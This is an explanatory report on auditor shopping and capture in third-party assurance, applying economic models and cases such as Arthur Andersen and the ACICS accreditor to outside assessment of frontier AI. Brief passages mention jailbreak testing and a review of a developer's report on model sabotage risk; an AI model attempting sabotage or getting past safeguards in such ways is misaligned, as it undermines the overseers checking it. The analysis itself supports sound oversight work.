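# Auditor shopping and capture in third-party AI assurance

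## Third-party assurance, and what shopping and capture mean

In third-party assurance, an outside body assesses an organisation, or something it makes, so that other people can rely on the result. Accountants audit company accounts, rating agencies grade bonds, accreditors judge colleges and garages test cars. The practice is young in artificial intelligence (AI). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people to assess the safety of the most capable, or "frontier", systems. Political interest is growing faster than that workforce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's article *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes state laws, federal bills, executive action and appeals from industry that would all make outside assessment of AI more formal. Some of them rely on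 independent verification organizations (IVOs), the name in recent US laws and bills for AI assessors that a government designates or licenses.

Auditor shopping and capture are two old worries about third-party assurance. Auditor shopping means choosing or switching assessors to get a more favourable result. Capture happens when an assessor gradually comes to favour the interests of those it assesses. Either can leave the public with an authentic report that is more reassuring than the facts justify.

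### The parties

The client is the organisation being assessed, and it usually chooses and pays the assessor. Depending on the field, the assessor may be called an auditor, accreditor, rating agency, evaluator or certifier. The public relies on the assessor's report and cannot repeat the work. It includes investors, customers, insurers and sometimes people who have never heard of the client. Most mature fields also have an overseer, which decides who may act as an assessor and can withdraw that permission.

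Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars, the MOT, has all four roles. The client is the car's owner, who chooses an approved test centre and pays for the test. The government's guide, *Getting an MOT*, gives the maximum fee for a car as £54.85. The assessor is the garage. The public are other road users, who depend on the brakes of cars they don't inspect. The overseer is the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). According to *I. Discipline*, the misconduct section of DVSA's testing guide, the agency re-examines recently tested cars, sends in mystery shoppers, sometimes with defects planted in the car, and can withdraw a garage's authorisation for up to five years. The guide also lists "deliberate failure of minor items to encourage trade" as an offence. A garage that does repairs can profit from failing a car, as well as from giving easy passes that bring customers back each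 year.

A back-check is a second, independent assessment made to test whether the first was accurate. The DVSA runs one every year on a random sample of vehicles. In 2023-24 its examiners retested 1,487 vehicles and, according to What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars*, disagreed with the garage's result for 13.7% of them. 10.7% had passed and should have failed, while 3.0% had failed and should have passed. The higher share of wrongful passes may suggest that testers do customers favours, but it doesn't establish it. If most cars pass, garages have more passes to get wrong, and a tester can miss a worn tyre through haste as easily as ignore it as a favour.

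Overseers can also use recognition, outcome-based oversight and rotation. Recognition is a government's decision that an assessor's judgments count for a legal purpose. For instance, US recognition of the college accreditor ACICS gave colleges that ACICS approved access to federal student aid. Outcome-based oversight judges an assessor by what later happens to the organisations it approved, regardless of its written procedures. Rotation requires a client to change its assessor, or the individual in charge, after a fixed term. In US higher education an accreditor judges colleges, but *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses "accreditation" in the sense common elsewhere, a check on whether an assessing body is itself competent.

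In AI, the client is a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the assessor may be a non-profit such as METR, a security firm or a government institute. Developers keep much of the evidence private, often for good reason, so the assessor has to turn private evidence into a conclusion that outsiders can use. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "evidence-laundering". The term is not meant as a slur, but it does reflect a difficulty, since the public receives the conclusion without being able to check it. Oversight of the assessors is the least developed part of the chain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of US listed companies.

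Groves and colleagues use "third-party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the client, so they would class many AI assessments as second-party. Brundage and colleagues follow the wider usage, which covers any outside body, paid or unpaid.

### What AI assessors examine

Most of the work so far concerns models. Assessors measure what a model can do and, increasingly, what it tends to do, with most attention to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and to deception. Specialists such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a system to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. An assessor can also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the policy that states which dangers it will test for and what precautions it will take as its models grow more capable. This requires reading internal documents and questioning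 the company's reasoning as well as running tests. METR did some of this when it reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. But at the end of 2025 Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and they found that companies' claims about their precautions were often too vague to verify.

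### The client-pays model

Under the client-pays model, the organisation under assessment pays the assessor's fee. This is awkward because an auditor also owes a duty to the public. In a 1984 case about the accounting firm Arthur Young, the US Supreme Court said that an auditor who certifies a company's public reports takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". *The Accounting Profession* (Peters, 1985), a speech to accountants by a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, quotes this passage.

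Clients still pay their own assessors because the clients hold nearly everything an assessor needs. They have the information, which in AI includes training records, incident reports and staff who remember why they made a decision. They can refuse access to anyone the law does not require them to admit. They also have the budget and a reason to spend it, since a clean report helps to sell shares, degrees or software. The people who rely on the report are many and scattered, and each would rather someone else paid for it.

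Governments sometimes do the work themselves, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most can hire and keep enough specialists to match the industry's pace. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) adds that when clients buy audits, auditing firms have a reason to build capacity and a wider range of skills, but it warns that the hope of repeat business puts their independence at risk.

The AI field has not yet settled on one way to pay assessors. Philanthropy and developers both fund them now, and the proposed alternatives include payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these alternatives because there is little evidence on how they perform. But Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from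 a central fund.

The client usually both chooses and pays the auditor, but these are separate powers. A developer that gives an unpaid non-profit access to its models has still chosen its auditor, while one that pays a levy may have no say in who audits it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) focuses on choice, arguing that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This slightly overstates the case, because British and American government institutes have also tested models before release, although developers took part voluntarily.

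### Auditor shopping

Accountants call auditor shopping "opinion shopping". In *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) quote the SEC's 1988 definition of it as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that serves the company's reporting objectives, even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting.

Peters gave a textbook case of auditor shopping. Broadview Financial Corporation, a savings and loan holding company, sold undeveloped land and booked a $4 million fee from the sale as revenue, though the money came from a loan Broadview had provided to finance the purchase. When its auditors learned this, they told Broadview to restate its accounts. Broadview resisted and tried four more of the "Big Eight" accounting firms of the day until it found one that would accept its treatment of the fee.

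Companies under the SEC's rules must report a change of auditor, so switching after a bad result, as Broadview did, leaves a record. The commission received 678 such reports in fiscal 1984. Most switches look innocent. Historically, few of the reports had mentioned a disagreement over accounting, and Peters conceded that many clients move for lower fees or a broader range of services.

A more careful client chooses a lenient assessor at the start, so there is no switch to report. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists the risk that developers select auditors especially favourable to them, and proposes early access for assessors the developer did not pick. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) also counts keeping an amenable auditor as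 shopping, so a low rate of switching is poor evidence that clients are not shopping.

A client can also commission several assessments and publish only the most favorable, which can mislead the public even if no assessor is lenient. Suppose a new model has a flaw that should stop its release, and a competent, honest assessor has a 20% chance of missing it. If the developer hires five such assessors under confidentiality agreements and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer can then publish a clean report and withhold the others, so the public is much more likely to read a wrong report than if the developer had hired one assessor and published whatever came back. This advantage shrinks if the assessors tend to miss the same flaws, and disappears if their results always coincide. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes the general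 point that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading.

In scope shopping, a developer keeps the same assessor but narrows what it may examine, so that weaknesses fall outside the report. A developer might submit its public chatbot and leave out the stronger model its own engineers use. The report can then miss the main danger even if everything in it is accurate.

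Finally, a developer can choose a lenient jurisdiction. If a certificate from either of two states satisfies its customers or the law, it can apply in the one with the easier standard or the more obliging assessors, much as shipowners choose which country to register their ships in.

### Capture

Shopping is something a client does, while capture happens to an assessor or a regulator and may not require any action by the client.

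The most obvious route to capture is dependence on fees. Other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An assessor that worked only for frontier AI developers, and earned the same amount from each, would need ten clients to keep each at 10%, or seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suspect that an industry this small may need a looser limit, which would be practical but would let assessors depend more heavily on each client.

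People also move between assessors and developers. A tester who recently left a developer, or hopes to join it soon, has a reason to be lenient. AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors founded in December 2025, requires disclosure of possible conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), a hostile critic of the forum, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for the forum's members, also want cooling-off periods, which are compulsory gaps between working for an assessor and working for its client. But they fear that long gaps would leave too few qualified people, and suggest giving a developer's recent employees only narrow, subordinate roles in an audit.

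An assessor can share a developer's outlook without being offered money or a job. When assessors and developers come from the same small circle, an assessor may find the developer's assumptions natural, including those about which dangers are worth testing for.

An assessor also needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise that access. A charity faces this pressure as much as a firm does, so abolishing the client's fee would not remove it.

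A hypothetical non-profit takes no money from a developer and has tested each of its models for four years. The developer has never considered using anyone else. Each draft goes to the company for factual corrections, and the testers learn which phrases lead to a week of argument just as they are asking for access to the next model. In the fourth year they describe as "moderate" a weakness they would have called "serious" in the first, and they believe what they wrote. The assessor has become more lenient even though the developer has not switched assessors or paid or threatened anyone.

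### Fraud, honest disagreement and the other "regulatory capture"

Fraud involves deliberate deception, as when a garage certifies a car it never looked at or a developer gives its assessor doctored test logs. Shopping and capture can happen with or without deception. Broadview, for example, at first failed to tell its auditors where the $4 million came from, then sought other opinions after they found out. Penalties for lying would apply to that concealment, but not to a client that tells every assessor the truth and hires the most lenient one.

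Honest differences of judgment are harder to separate from shopping. DeFond and colleagues note that managers and auditors can legitimately disagree about an accounting estimate, and that a new auditor may accept a doubtful figure because it knows less about the client than the old one did. AI leaves more room for disagreement. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that it is "very, very difficult" to do a repeatable test of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, because an agent can meet so many different situations. Two good assessors may therefore reach different verdicts on the same agent. Shoppers also exploit such differences, since a client gains nothing by looking around if every assessor would give the same answer. One generous report therefore proves neither shopping nor capture. The evidence has to come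 from patterns, such as clients moving toward the assessors who pass more of their customers, or an assessor becoming more lenient with the clients who pay it most.

"Regulatory capture" has another common meaning, in which large firms shape the rules to keep out rivals. An established developer might welcome an expensive audit requirement that a start-up could not meet, and Brundage and colleagues accept that small companies without the capacity for even a basic audit might give up launching products. In this kind of capture, assessors can be strict, and their strictness benefits the established firm.

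## Economic models of clients who choose their own assessor

A client that chooses its own assessor can shop around for a favourable result and can reward an assessor for being generous. Economists have modelled both since the early 1980s, usually for company auditors, rating agencies or technical standards bodies. Their conclusions about the harm depend heavily on whether they assume that assessors report what they find and that readers allow for the client having chosen the assessor.

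### Honest assessors who disagree

In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp modelled shopping among honest credit rating agencies, which grade bonds and similar assets by their risk of default. Each agency in the model makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, meaning its errors average zero. The issuer selling the asset can collect several forecasts and publish the one it likes. Forecasts of a simple asset are nearly the same, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them. Forecasts of a complex asset vary more, so the highest tends to be well above the true value, and buyers who trust it pay too much.

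Skreta and Veldkamp's model was meant to explain the timing of the inflated ratings that came to light in the financial crisis of 2007-2008. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and upgrades had been more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis, so the conflict of interest was too old to explain a recent change by itself. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that assets had become more complex, which gave issuers a reason to shop for ratings, something they had long been able to do. In their model, ratings inflation grows as assets become harder to assess, even if nobody becomes less honest.

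Suppose, for illustration, that assessors' scores scatter around a system's true quality with a standard deviation of one point, and that the system's true quality is one point below the pass mark. A single honest assessor would pass it by mistake 16% of the time. If the client commissions three assessments and publishes the best, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.84³, or 40%. With five assessments, it rises to 58%.

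These figures assume that assessors make independent errors, which is unlikely if they share training, software or test questions. The table shows how the same system's chance of at least one pass changes as the correlation between the assessors' errors rises.

| Assessments commissioned | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 32% | 23% |
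| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% |

However, shared methods among assessors are a poor defence against auditor shopping. They make shopping less effective only by making a second opinion less informative, so if one assessor misses a flaw, the others probably will too.

Lasting differences in leniency have the opposite effect. Suppose one assessor always scores a point higher than its peers, so it passes the same system 50% of the time instead of 16%. A client that knows this can triple its chances with a single assessment by going there first, and it can return every year with nothing to hide. A client relying on luck needs about six attempts on average to get its first pass. It has to pay for all of them and keep the failures quiet, and the next year it starts again at 16%.

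Readers could in principle correct for selection. If they knew that the client had published the best of five independent assessments, they could raise the pass mark by about 0.8 points, which would bring the system's chance of passing back down to 16%. But they would need to know how many assessments the client had commissioned, and a client that hides bad results also hides that number.

### Certifiers known to be soft or tough

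Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, assume much shrewder readers. In their model, the owner of a technology seeks an endorsement from an outside body, and potential adopters know how sympathetic each body is to owners. The owner therefore faces a trade-off, because a tougher body is less likely to endorse the technology but its endorsement is more persuasive.

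Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model simply. Users get a benefit of a + b + c from adopting the technology, where a is the strength that everyone can see, b is quality that only the certifier will discover, and c is the value of any concession the owner makes, such as licensing its patents for free. Users adopt if they expect the total to be positive. The certifier also gives a weight of α to the owner's profit, π, so it endorses the technology whenever a + b + c + απ is at least zero. A certifier with a high α is friendly to owners and will sometimes endorse a technology that is slightly bad for users.

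In a simple example of the owner's choice, there are no concessions, the owner's profit is 1, and hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1. A technology with a visible strength of −0.2 won't sell without an endorsement, because its average hidden quality is zero. The softest certifier whose endorsement would persuade users gives the owner's profit a weight of 0.8. It endorses everything with hidden quality above −0.6, which is 80% of cases. The average hidden quality of what it endorses is +0.2, just enough to persuade users. That certifier's endorsement would not persuade anyone if the visible strength were −0.4, so the owner of such a technology has to go to a tougher certifier, with a weight of 0.6, which endorses only 60% of cases.

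The model predicts, contrary to the usual suspicion about shoppers, that owners of weak technologies choose tougher certifiers and make larger concessions, while owners of strong ones can choose a friendly certifier. Chiao and colleagues tested this on nearly 60 standards bodies, most of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. Bodies friendlier to owners asked for fewer concessions. They also tended to work in more mature fields, which the researchers took as a rough sign of more attractive technology. The link between friendliness and concessions was considerably stronger in fields with many competing bodies, as an extension of the model had predicted. The support for the model is modest because two of the three researchers had devised it and the sample left out bodies that had already closed.

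Lerner and Tirole therefore worry little about letting clients choose their certifier. They conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the standard is attractive. This conclusion assumes that users are free to refuse and that they discount a friendly certifier's endorsement. If the law or a contract requires only a certificate from any approved body, users no longer have to be persuaded. The owner in the example could then pass over the certifier that endorses 80% of cases and look for one that endorses all of them.

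### An auditor with a client to lose

In the models so far, assessors have fixed habits and the client picks among them. An assessor may also change its behaviour to keep a client. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, gave the best-known account of this in two 1981 papers. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes and criticises her account.

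DeAngelo assumed that an auditor learns about a client over time, so the first audit costs more than later ones. In an invented example, the first audit costs the auditor $1.4 million and each later one costs $1 million. The incumbent can charge $1.1 million in later years, because a rival would have to learn the business from scratch and the client would have the trouble of switching. Auditors competing for the work can foresee four years of $100,000 profits, so they bid the first year's fee down to $1 million and take a $400,000 loss, which accountants call "lowballing". If the client leaves after the second audit, the auditor never recovers $300,000 of that loss.

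An auditor's later profits from a client are "client-specific quasi-rents", meaning earnings above the avoidable cost of the work that depend on keeping that client. The client can pressure its auditor by threatening to take them away. But the auditor may also lose similar earnings from its other clients if people discover that it cheated for one. DeAngelo described these other earnings as a "collateral bond" against cheating, and predicted that larger audit firms would be more independent because they have more to lose.

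Simunic and Stein doubted parts of the argument, which depends on auditing having a significant learning curve. In 1986 nobody had shown that it does. DeAngelo's second paper defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Simunic and Stein found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovery very vague. A large bond gives an auditor a reason to report what it finds, but it is less clear why it would make the auditor better at finding breaches, and clients exploit this gap when they shop for scope.

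Later work partly supports DeAngelo's account of fees. Cho, Kwon and Krishnan (2021), in *Audit fee lowballing*, found that auditors who start with low fees tend to raise them later. They found no significant relation between these increases and the quality of subsequent audits, which suggests that clients often don't use their leverage over auditors or that something else outweighs it.

The assessor's decision comes down to a comparison. Leniency pays when

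r × V > p × L

where r is the added risk of losing the client if the assessor is strict, V is the value of the client to the assessor, p is the chance that someone will catch the assessor being lenient, and L is what it loses in that case. Take some invented numbers again. If strictness raises the risk of losing a $10 million client by half, then r × V is $5 million. If the chance of being caught is 2%, L must exceed $250 million before honesty is the better bargain. An assessor whose clients are all worth $10 million would need more than 25 others, and would have to expect to lose every one of them.

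The result is very sensitive to p. At 10% the necessary loss falls to $50 million, or five other clients. Delay raises the necessary loss, from $250 million to about $540 million if exposure would come ten years later and the assessor discounts the future at 8% a year. The value of r depends on the other assessors in the market. It is close to zero when all of them would give the same verdict, so one lenient firm can put pressure on all the strict ones.

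Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, uses the same elements to make the optimistic case that quasi-rents keep auditors honest. He sees fee income spread over many clients as the key private incentive, and wants regulation to work with these safeguards. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how individual audit offices treat their larger clients, offers some support. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, a warning that the company might not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, which leave managers less room to adjust profits. Fee dependence alone would produce the opposite pattern. The study attributes the results to auditors' concern for their reputations, though a large client's failure is also more likely to end in an expensive lawsuit.

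### Competition among rating agencies

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010 working paper; revised version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2012) combines selection and retention in one model. A rating agency examines an asset and gets a private, usually correct signal of whether it is good or bad. The agency then proposes a rating to the issuer, who pays only if the issuer decides to publish it. Some investors are sophisticated and take the agency's motives into account, while the rest are "trusting" and take ratings at face value. Trusting investors may be managing other people's money for pay that hardly depends on the result, or working under rules that let them buy only highly rated assets.

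No issuer will pay for a bad rating, so an agency that sees a bad signal must either lie or lose the fee. If it lies and the asset later defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than its expected loss from a damaged reputation. Suppose 90% of assets with a bad signal are in fact bad, and 20% of bad assets default. An agency that lies then has an 18% chance (0.9 × 0.2) of being exposed. If its reputation is worth $50 million, it will inflate the rating for any fee above $9 million.

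The models predict that agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when many investors are trusting and defaults are rare, and for issuers who bring repeat business or large deals. They also predict that better analysis has a mixed effect, because it makes a good rating more valuable to sell but a false one easier to expose.

Bolton and colleagues found that two competing honest agencies can leave the market worse off than one, even though two should give investors more information. If each agency's signal is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a single agency gives a bad asset a good rating 20% of the time. With two agencies, the asset gets at least one good rating 36% of the time, and the issuer can buy and publish only that one. Trusting investors then overpay, and the issuer may set a price so high that sophisticated investors stay out of the market.

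Monopoly is not necessarily safe, because two honest agencies still do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. However, Bolton and colleagues found that two agencies can be honest where a single one would inflate only when few investors are trusting. In a two-period version of the model, where the agencies' future profits determine what their reputations are worth, monopoly always did better. They did not model an unlimited future, in which reputations might work differently. Their own earlier model of banks that advise customers on financial products reached the opposite conclusion, that competition reduces overselling, because banks there want to distinguish their products from each other's. A bond issuer can buy ratings from either agency or both, so the agencies gain less by differentiating themselves. More competition among assessors is therefore harmful mainly when clients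 can pick which results the public sees.

The model also distinguishes between upfront payment and compulsory publication, two remedies that people often conflate. In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that issuers would pay them before the analysis began, whatever the result. In the model, upfront payment removes an agency's reason to inflate ratings but leaves the issuer free to suppress a bad one. Compulsory publication of every rating prevents suppression, and the two rules together produce the best outcome the agencies' information allows. Requiring issuers to buy a rating from both of the model's agencies achieves the same outcome. But an agency paid in advance has little reason to work hard, so Bolton and colleagues would add oversight of its methods. They also warn that informal conversations between issuers and agencies could let some shopping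 continue out of sight.

Secrecy also affects the order in which clients approach certifiers. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole modelled sellers who choose among certifiers with different standards, such as scientific journals and rating agencies. According to Bolton and colleagues, sellers may try a demanding certifier first if nobody will learn of a rejection, then turn to less demanding ones. A seller with a certificate from a less demanding certifier may therefore have several undisclosed rejections from stricter ones.

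### Reputation and the fall of Arthur Andersen

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that clients pay for an assessor's credibility, so an assessor that loses it will soon lose its clients. They can cite Arthur Andersen, which was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after concealing debts and overstating its profits. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents, prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice, and clients left in large numbers. By the end of August 2002, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but the firm had already lost its practice.

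Andersen's collapse shows that L can be as large as the whole firm, but it is much weaker evidence that a large L keeps assessors strict. Andersen had about as much collateral at stake as any auditor in the world, so under DeAngelo's model it would have been among the most independent. It may have failed partly because a firm's incentives differ from those of the people who work for it. Losing Enron would have been a setback for the global firm but a disaster for the partners who handled the account, and most of the reputation they put at risk belonged to colleagues elsewhere. It is also hard to say how much of the punishment came from disappointed customers and how much from prosecutors. However, a single failure doesn't show how often fear for the firm's reputation led Andersen or its rivals to refuse a client.

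The rating agencies' mistakes before 2008 were very public, yet Bolton and colleagues noted in 2010 that the agencies had suffered nothing like Andersen's downfall. Regulators had written the approved agencies' ratings into their rules, so many investors needed a rating whatever they thought of the agency that gave it. For decades, regulators had approved few new agencies. The agencies had also won most of the lawsuits against them, partly by arguing that ratings were free speech.

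Reputation is an especially weak check on assessors when failures are rare. In the two-period model, an agency with an 18% chance of exposure, as in the earlier example, stays honest in the first period only if the second is worth at least 5.6 times as much to it. If bad assets default only 2% of the time, the second period must be worth about 56 times as much. Rare failures are also hard to learn from. Suppose that 1% of the systems approved by a strict assessor fail each year, compared with 2% for a lenient one, and that each assessor has 20 clients. Over five years, the lenient assessor has a 13% chance of no failures, while the strict one has a 63% chance of at least one. A sensible customer who compared only their records could easily choose the lenient one.

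An assessor can even profit by exploiting its own reputation for honesty. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which an agency reports accurately until investors trust it, then uses that trust to collect fees for inflated ratings. A long record of honesty is some reassurance in such a market, but it is also when an inflated rating would earn the agency the most.

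Reputation also depends on customers who will pay more for strictness, and some do. Simunic and Stein mention companies that leave a satisfactory local accountant for a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public, which makes sense if a respected auditor reassures investors. But the price evidence they reviewed in 1986 was mixed. Across 397 American audits, the eight largest firms charged no more than smaller ones, while in a sample of 136 Australian companies they charged significantly more. When 51 listed companies moved between large and small auditors, their share prices moved in the expected directions, but the changes were not statistically significant.

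A client that only needs a pass won't pay such a premium. Car owners rarely boast about which garage did their MOT, and a certificate from a strict garage has the same legal value as one from an easy garage. In such a market, a reputation for strictness drives clients away, so assessors benefit more from being known as quick and accommodating.

### Conditions that favour shopping

The models suggest that shopping is most tempting, and most harmful, under the following conditions. These conditions reinforce one another, but a client doesn't need all of them. A client that can hide bad results can keep trying assessors until it gets a good result by luck, while one that already knows a lenient assessor can go there first and have no bad results to hide.

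- The client needs a pass to sell its product or satisfy the law, so failure is expensive and any approved assessor's pass will do.
- Customers, investors and insurers offer no better terms to a client that has satisfied a strict assessor.
- Clients can tell in advance which assessors are lenient, from published pass rates, consultants or talk within the industry, while the public cannot.
- Switching is cheap, because a new assessor can learn the client's business quickly and nobody asks why the old one left.
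- The client can keep bad results private, including drafts, abandoned assessments and the number of assessors it has tried.
- Assessors face weak liability, so that the worst likely consequence of a wrong pass is embarrassment some years later.

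## The college accreditor ACICS: growth, loss of recognition and where its colleges went

American college accreditation has several of the features that make shopping for a lenient assessor tempting. Students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges approved by an accreditor that the US Department of Education recognises, and any recognised accreditor's approval gives access to the same aid, however strict the accreditor is. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), whose members were mostly for-profit colleges, lost federal recognition in 2016, regained it in 2018 and lost it for good in 2022. The dispute produced an unusually full official record of ACICS's failings, but there is much less evidence about why colleges chose it.

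### How recognition works

Colleges pay their accreditors, mainly through membership dues and fees for reviews. These payments are tiny compared with the federal aid that accreditation makes available to colleges. In *ACICS Must Go*, a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Miller (2016) calculated that ACICS gave its colleges access to about $3.3 billion of federal aid in one year. In testimony to Congress, Miller put the 12 main accreditors' combined spending on quality assurance at $75 million in 2013, about $1 for every $1,700 of aid that their approval made available. ACICS's members also had a say in the standards it applied to them. In 2016 it had to send them revised standards for approval.

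An accreditor applies to the U.S. Department of Education for recognition, and career staff compare its evidence with federal criteria. They send the accreditor a draft report, allow 30 days for a reply and then recommend a decision. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) hears testimony and votes on its own recommendation. A senior official then decides within 90 days, and the accreditor can appeal to the Secretary of Education and then to the federal courts. Recognition lasts at most five years (U.S. Department of Education, 2021). If an accreditor fails a criterion, the Department can give it up to 12 months to comply instead of ending its recognition. Much of the fight over ACICS was about whether it could have complied within 12 months.

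The House, the Senate and the Secretary choose NACIQI's members. Congress has restricted what they may judge, so they focus more on whether an accreditor has standards in the required areas and applies them than on how demanding those standards are. Many members come from the sector. In 2016 they included the chancellor of Keiser University and an official of another accreditor. NACIQI's *Report of the Meeting* (2016) also records recusals, including the chancellor's from the vote on an accreditor of health schools.

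The Department now wants more accreditors. In February 2026 it issued a non-binding rule to make recognition easier for new ones and promised to review a full petition in six to twelve months, according to Insight Into Academia's *ED Continues Push to Break Up Accreditation 'Monopolies'*. New accreditors would give colleges more places to apply. They would not necessarily be lenient, but New America's *Meet the Would-Be Accreditors Tied to Predatory For-Profit Colleges* found that many aspiring accreditors employed people with a history in low-quality for-profit education.

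### Corinthian and ITT

ACICS began in 1912 and first won federal recognition in 1956. It later gained permission to accredit master's degrees and distance education. At its 2011 review, the Department of Education found 12 areas of non-compliance and refused to let it accredit doctoral programmes. After a further review in 2013, ACICS received three more years of recognition.

During those years ACICS was approving campuses of Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, two large for-profit chains. It renewed several Corinthian campuses in 2013, months before the Department began demanding documents about the chain's job placement rates, the share of graduates who found suitable work. The Department delayed Corinthian's federal money in June 2014, which forced the company to wind down, and investigators later found widespread falsification of its placement rates. In November 2014, ACICS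 put two Corinthian campuses on its "honor roll" of colleges with an excellent understanding of accreditation. In late 2015, when the company was already bankrupt, ACICS first ordered Corinthian campuses to show why they should keep their accreditation.

The evidence on ITT is less damning. ACICS put 22 ITT campuses on the honor roll between 2009 and 2011, before the state and federal investigations that Miller lists, which date from 2014 and 2015. ACICS issued ITT a show-cause order in April 2016. ITT closed that September, after the Department barred it from offering aid to new students.

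ACICS denied making a mistake over Corinthian. Its former director, Albert Gray, told senators that it had found no evidence that Corinthian lied to or defrauded students. ACICS also told the Center for American Progress that it had found 31 problems at 22 campuses in 106 reviews of Corinthian campuses, and that the colleges had fixed nearly all of them. It refused Miller's request for documents from those reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers missed the false placement rates or noticed something and didn't act on it.

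Some Corinthian campuses had a different accreditor, the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC), which allows a rough comparison of two assessors with the same client. In December 2010, ACCSC began questioning placement rates at a campus in Georgia. In May 2014, before the Department acted, it made Corinthian get independent verification of at least a quarter of the placements at ACCSC campuses. Miller found no public sign of similar action by ACICS. But ACCSC had dropped its earlier questions when Corinthian closed the Georgia campus, and no accreditor withdrew approval from Corinthian before the government stepped in, so ACCSC's closer scrutiny did not protect students much better.

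### The 2016 termination

In June 2016 Department staff reported that ACICS failed 21 criteria and recommended ending its recognition. They found at least three cases in which other authorities had acted against a college over false or low placement rates while ACICS left the college accredited, despite already having clear evidence. The evidence often came from ACICS's own visiting teams.

The NACIQI (2016) hearing transcript gives some examples. At the Michigan Jewish Institute, ACICS's visitors couldn't make sense of the student transcripts or work out who was on the staff. When the Department later asked about the college, ACICS replied that everything was fine. A Wisconsin state agency repeatedly found a school's placement information unreliable and copied ACICS on its letters, but according to a Department lawyer, ACICS did nothing. Ralph Wolff, one of the two committee members who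 led the review, said a single lapse would not justify ending recognition and the question was whether there was a pattern. The committee voted 10–3 to recommend termination.

By then ACICS had replaced its director and drafted a long list of reforms. It argued that it met all the criteria, could supply proof by April 2017 that the reforms worked, and would fix most remaining issues by that August. Steve Porcelli, who presented the staff's case, called the reforms excellent but told the committee, "You can put anything on paper and promise it." He noted that ACICS had made a strong start on verifying placement rates after 2013 and then fallen short.

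The senior official agreed with the staff in September. On December 12, Secretary John King upheld the termination, finding that ACICS failed at least five criteria and was unlikely to meet them within a year.

### The lawsuit and the restoration

ACICS sued three days later. In March 2016 the Department had sent it two sets of questions, one about colleges under investigation and the other about particular criteria. ACICS answered the second set in May, under an extension from the Department, but officials left those answers out of their review. In March 2018 Judge Walton ruled that the officials had broken the law by ignoring relevant evidence, including evidence about ACICS's new checks on placement rates. He sent the decision back to the Department without ruling that ACICS deserved recognition.

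The new Secretary, Betsy DeVos, restored ACICS's recognition in April 2018 while the Department reconsidered. The U.S. Department of Education's *Corrected Senior Department Official's Response to ACICS* (2018) concluded that ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria and had probably met many of them in 2016. ACICS still fell short on the competence of its representatives and on conflicts of interest. DeVos accepted this in November and gave ACICS 12 months to fix both problems.

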